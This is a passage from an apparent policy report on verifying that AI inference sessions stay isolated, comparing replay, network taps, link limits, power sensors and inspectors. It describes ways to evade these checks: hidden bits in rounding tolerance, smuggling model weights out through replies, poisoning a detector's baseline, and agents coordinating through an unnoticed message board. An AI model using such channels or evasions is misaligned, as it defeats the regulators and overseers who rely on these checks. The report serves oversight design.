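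Baker and colleagues also distinguish between checking that declared work is what the operator says it is and checking that nothing else is running. An isolation claim needs both checks, because the records may omit some of a session's inputs or entire sessions.

| Method | What it can test | Access it needs | Has anyone built it? | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box tests | Whether one account's sessions affect another's | Ordinary customer accounts | Yes, for caches and load | None |
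| Inspection of code and settings | Whether the software keeps sessions apart by design | Source code, settings and engineers | Partly, in security audits | Chip features, if they confirm which code is running |
| Replay of sampled sessions | Whether an output follows from its recorded inputs | Session records and the model's weights | In research, mostly on NVIDIA chips | Sensors, which Baker and colleagues pair with re-running work |
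| Network taps | Whether the records of outside traffic are complete | Every cable into the data centre, and stored text | Only as a software simulation | Network taps |
| Link limits | Whether groups of chips can run one large model together | Cables, switches and cameras | No, but most of the parts exist | Closest to network taps |
| Power sensors | Whether chips do the declared kind of work | A probe on the power supply | On single chips | Sensors |

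### Tests from outside

Anyone with two accounts can test whether a service shares caches between customers or lets one customer's load slow another's replies, and auditors have already run such tests on commercial services. A regulator could run them without warning from ordinary-looking accounts, so the provider could not send them to specially prepared servers. The regulator could also save a long random string in one account's memory and check whether sessions in other accounts ever produce it.

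Outside tests reveal only effects between accounts that the regulator controls. They can't reach the agents that a company runs for itself, which are the sessions it has most reason to link. They also miss an orchestrator that moves text between sessions on a customer's own computer. But they are cheap and ready to use, and the results could help a regulator decide where to look more closely.

### Reading the code and settings

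Inspectors who can read the serving software could look for the faults that laboratory experiments have exposed. They would check whether every cache label includes the customer's identity, whether the connector to a shared store passes that identity on, and whether the software sets its rounding scale separately for each token. They would also trace every route by which stored notes or files can enter a prompt, both in customers' sessions and in the company's internal agents.

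Security auditors already get part of the access needed to check isolation, and a domestic regulator could probably obtain the rest by law. However, the code that inspectors read may not be the code that runs. On hardware that supports it, attestation can show whether the two match. On other hardware, inspectors could compare the files on randomly chosen servers with the approved copy.

Rival governments would be much more reluctant to allow this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that foreign inspectors with access to code might have to live on site, with restricted contact with their own country. If AI were advancing quickly, the secrets they learned might be out of date within months or a couple of years.

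### Replaying sessions

Replay can catch links between sessions that inspectors miss in the code. The provider records each session's input text, output text, and seed, the number that determines the model's random word choices. The regulator picks some sessions and runs their recorded inputs through the same model, with the same seeds, on a machine it trusts. If the provider had added notes from another session to a prompt without recording them, the replayed text would probably differ from the recorded output.

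Rounding complicates the comparison because an honest replay can also differ slightly from the original. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *DiFR* by measuring how far each token departs from what a trusted copy of the model predicts with the same seed. Their method adds nothing to the provider's costs, and they have released a version for vLLM. But any tolerance for rounding leaves room to hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this capacity at about 0.1 bits per token, which is 5 bits a second for a session in the running example.

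Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most current software needs no tolerance at all. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit, even on different physical chips of the same type, as long as five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- the way the provider divides the model among its chips
- the software versions
- the number of sessions in each batch.

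The first four rarely change, and the fifth adds one number to the record of each pass through the chips. If some sessions in a pass are still processing their prompts while others generate text, the provider must also record each session's length and which of the two it is doing. The exceptions were a few models with weights compressed to integers, whose software added numbers in whatever order the chip happened to finish them.

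In one of these results, adding other sessions to a batch usually changed the first session's numbers slightly, but changing the content of those other sessions never did. An inspector could therefore replay a session with filler text in a batch of the same size and shape, without seeing anyone else's conversation. If the replayed numbers matched the originals exactly, that would be strong evidence that the content of the neighbouring sessions had no effect. A mismatch could reveal a setting like the shared rounding scale that Foerster and colleagues exploited.

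The inspector may not need the same type of chip as the provider. Cankaya wrote software that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, and it reproduced the intermediate results of a 4-billion-parameter model bit for bit. The software does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or chips from other manufacturers, which Anthropic also uses.

Providers could make replay simpler by using batch-invariant routines, but estimates of how much these slow serving vary widely. For the routines that Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025, Cankaya gives a throughput loss of about 20 per cent, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5 per cent. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own version. *LLM-42* proposes generating text with the fast routines, rechecking it in passes of a fixed shape before release, and redoing any tokens that don't match.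 A provider could then limit the extra computation to traffic that needs exact results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports routines for one part of the model, its linear layers, that give identical results on three generations of NVIDIA chips.

A regulator might prefer providers not to use batch-invariant routines, because they remove evidence that could reveal undeclared sessions. As Cankaya points out, ordinary routines leave traces of the batch size in the output, so a provider that ran undeclared sessions in the same batch as declared ones could produce output that did not match its records.

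Replay cannot detect a link between sessions if the information passes through the recorded inputs. If a customer pastes one agent's report into another agent's prompt, both sessions will still replay perfectly.

### How many records to check

An inspector can learn a lot about a huge service from a small random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that n randomly chosen records include at least one false record is:

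chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1 per cent of records are false and a regulator checks 3,200 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent. The total number of records barely affects this chance, provided it is much larger than the sample.

In a service with ten million simultaneous sessions, 0.1 per cent is 10,000 sessions, which run at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in the running example. A group big enough to reach Aguirre's 2025 limit would be far easier to find, because it would contain ten million sessions. Even in a service with 100 million sessions, that is a tenth of the total, and 30 records would include at least one of the group's sessions with the same 96 per cent probability. The 2024 limit allows only 1,000 sessions, or 0.01 per cent of a ten-million-session service, so the inspector would need 32,000 records. These figures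 assume that the group runs throughout the period the inspector samples. If it runs for one hour and the sample covers a day, it will make up a much smaller share of the records.

Replaying the sample takes very little compute. Cankaya assumes that sessions average 6,000 tokens and that the model uses 10¹¹ parameters per token, as in the running example. Replaying 3,200 such sessions takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a service at the 2025 limit would use in 0.04 seconds.

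The formula assumes an inspector can recognise a false record by examining it alone, but a link involves two sessions. If the inspector draws 3,200 sessions from ten million, the chance of drawing both ends of any particular link is about one in ten million, so comparing the sampled sessions with one another would find almost nothing. The inspector would have to trace each sampled session's inputs to their sources, so the provider would need to record whether each piece of text came from the user, a file, a tool or another session. For text from outside, the inspector would have to search the outputs of all the other sessions for a match.

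### Network taps

Sampling also fails if the provider can leave out records or rewrite them before the inspector arrives. Cankaya and colleagues propose to prevent this with taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap computes hashes of the passing data, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data, and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector later picks some hashes, and the operator must produce the matching data. The operator therefore has to store the data, but the inspector does not receive it.

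The device is also designed to remove hidden messages. It overwrites spare fields in the traffic with random numbers that both sides help generate, and it releases the data on a fixed schedule so the operator can't signal through timing. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

So far the team has only a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. The team expects a demonstration device to take a small group of engineers a few months. The largest remaining gap is that the model's replies can carry hidden messages. For a cluster of 200,000 chips at full output, 0.1 hidden bits per token adds up to about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would close most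 of that gap.

Taps at the edge of the data centre would capture the traffic of a customer's orchestrator, because each agent's report has to leave the data centre and come back in another agent's prompt. They would miss sessions that communicate inside the data centre, for example through a provider's memory feature or a message board on the provider's servers. Detecting that communication would require taps on the internal cables, which the team is still working on.

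### Limits on the links between chips

A regulator could restrict how much traffic can flow instead of recording it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else, for example one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second in each direction. This relies on groups of chips exchanging far more data in training than users send and receive as text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, they estimate 131 gigabytes a second per group for training and 85 kilobytes a second for serving.

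The same difference means that the limit cannot stop agents from cooperating. Groups of chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients, the corrections each group has computed for the model's weights. For a model with 10¹¹ parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange is about 200 gigabytes, while a message of 1,000 tokens between two agents is about 4 kilobytes. Over a link of one megabit a second, the gradients would take about 18 days to send and the message about a thirtieth of a second.

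If each message were 1,000 tokens, all the messages between agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project would have used only about a quarter of the capacity of one such link. A regulator can't solve this by lowering the limit, because a link too slow for agents' messages would also be too slow for customers' prompts and replies, which are text too.

Limits on the links between groups could still support the narrower claim that no single model runs quickly across several groups. A model spread over two groups has to pass thousands of intermediate numbers between them for every token. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, the slow link could carry only enough data for 12.5 tokens a second. That would be enough for one conversation, but not for the single, very fast system that worries Aguirre most.

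Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in less than two years. Inspectors would need cameras, regular visits and possibly metal shielding around each group to block hidden radios. The operator would also occasionally need a fast connection, because loading the Llama model over the slow link would take about 75 days. Services that generate images or video might need separate rules.

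### Measuring power

Sensors on a chip's power supply can reveal what kind of work the chip is doing. Kimpson (2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) clamped a probe to the supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the normal pattern of current while the chip served a small model or sat idle. A detector that had learned only these patterns flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

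The method depends on an honest recording of normal work at the start. When Kimpson mixed 18 periods of training into the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An operator could therefore defeat the detector by secretly training a model while inspectors made the recording.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss links between sessions. Scher and Thiergart expect a chip's activity to look much the same whether a model is answering questions about sport or about cybersecurity. Ten million agents working on one project would probably produce much the same chip activity as ten million strangers' chats of similar length.

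A power meter is also a poor guide to total computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work an operator could hide on NVIDIA A100 chips by making each operation use less energy. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. With the most favourable restrictions, which include letting the inspector re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent. In a data centre with a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, that would still be enough for 590,000 undeclared sessions in the running example.

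### Privacy against inspection

The most informative of these checks need the text of people's conversations. A service like Apple's Private Cloud Compute deletes that text as soon as it has replied, which is the best protection against one session's data reaching another. But an inspector then can't replay the session or find out whether the customer linked it to another one by putting another agent's work in the prompt.

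A company serving ten million sessions at once could easily store the text they produce. If each session writes 50 tokens a second, the total is about 2 gigabytes a second, or 5 petabytes in 30 days. The objection to storing it is privacy: Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, and notes that it is unclear whether privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would allow as much monitoring as enforcement would require.

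A provider could report only statistics, such as the number of simultaneous sessions in each account, the number with the same task label, and the fraction of tokens that came from a cache. The big providers already meter tokens and cache use for billing, and such totals reveal little about any individual. But a regulator would have to take the provider's word for the figures, and could not tell from them whether two accounts were working on the same problem.

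Sealed logs would preserve more evidence. The provider would encrypt each record, give the regulator its hash at once, and open only the records that the regulator drew at random or had grounds to suspect. If the provider and the regulator each held half of the key, neither could read the logs alone. But the hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the regulator received the hash, so a provider could still seal a false record undetected unless a network tap independently recorded the traffic. The logs would also attract hackers, and a court might order the provider to open them for an unrelated case.

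The provider could greatly reduce this risk by holding every session for an hour, letting the regulator draw a random sample, and deleting the rest. If the ten million simultaneous sessions last ten minutes each, the service handles about 1.4 billion a day, and a daily sample of 3,200 would preserve about one in 450,000. The regulator must draw the sample after the sessions end, because a provider that knew which sessions would be inspected could isolate only those. But the inspector would have only that hour to trace a sampled session's inputs to other sessions, and could not investigate a suspicion that arose a week later.

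Another option is to run the checks in a secure facility. The provider would send the sampled records to computers that both sides trust, where approved software would replay them and search for links. The inspector would see only whether the records passed. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has used similar technology to test a model confidentially, in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Checking a whole service this way would be much harder. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that rival states both trust "a tall order". Letting the provider study the tests may help it cheat and still pass, but otherwise it has to trust that the tests don't extract its secrets. The software would also have to recognise paraphrased text, since an orchestrator can easily reword one agent's report before giving it to another.

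### Inspectors inside AI companies

In late 2026 two leading AI companies gave outsiders a kind of access that would help with many of these checks. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that Anthropic had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

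People in such positions could read the serving code, watch engineers test a new release and ask why two systems share a database. They might also hear about a problem that never reached senior management, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents used for weeks before the company's leaders understood its importance.

However, these arrangements are a weak basis for enforcement. Both are voluntary, and each of OpenAI's assessors works within a scope agreed with the company. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. A regulator checking a legal cap would need to choose its own inspectors, set their scope and see the material a company redacts from public reports. The inspectors would still need logs and replay tools, because half a dozen people can't examine millions of sessions by hand.

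### A cooperative company and a hostile state

The value of each check depends on who might be cheating. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing inference and found that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use. But against a state that runs the AI service itself, 17 were inadequate and three offered only partial protection: attestation, signed records of an agent's tool calls, and rate limits. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, but the reasoning is convincing. Most of the methods depend on the platform reporting accurately and applying its own controls, and a state can build a platform that does neither.

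A domestic regulator is in a much better position. It could require a company to file a notice and certify that its sessions are isolated, as in the futures markets, and then test that claim with outside accounts, code inspections and replayed samples. A company that secretly linked millions of sessions would need the help of many engineers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, although their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Many isolation failures will be honest mistakes, which a company has reason to help the regulator find.

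A hostile state can choose loyal staff, punish whistleblowers and open its servers whenever no inspector is present. Treaty inspectors would therefore need equipment that the state could not secretly alter. In an earlier paper on hardware, Ansari found that the mechanisms most necessary for treaties are also the least mature. The paper cites an estimate that metering and similar controls on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

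Existing treaty proposals don't fill this gap. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, five restrict bandwidth or delay between chips, and only three include re-running declared work. In their table, Aguirre's proposal includes neither inspectors nor re-running, although it is the only one with a hard limit that clearly applies to inference.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching off any hardware whose use inspectors can't verify. A regulator enforcing a compute-rate cap could take a milder approach, refusing the isolation exemption and counting the whole cluster as one system.
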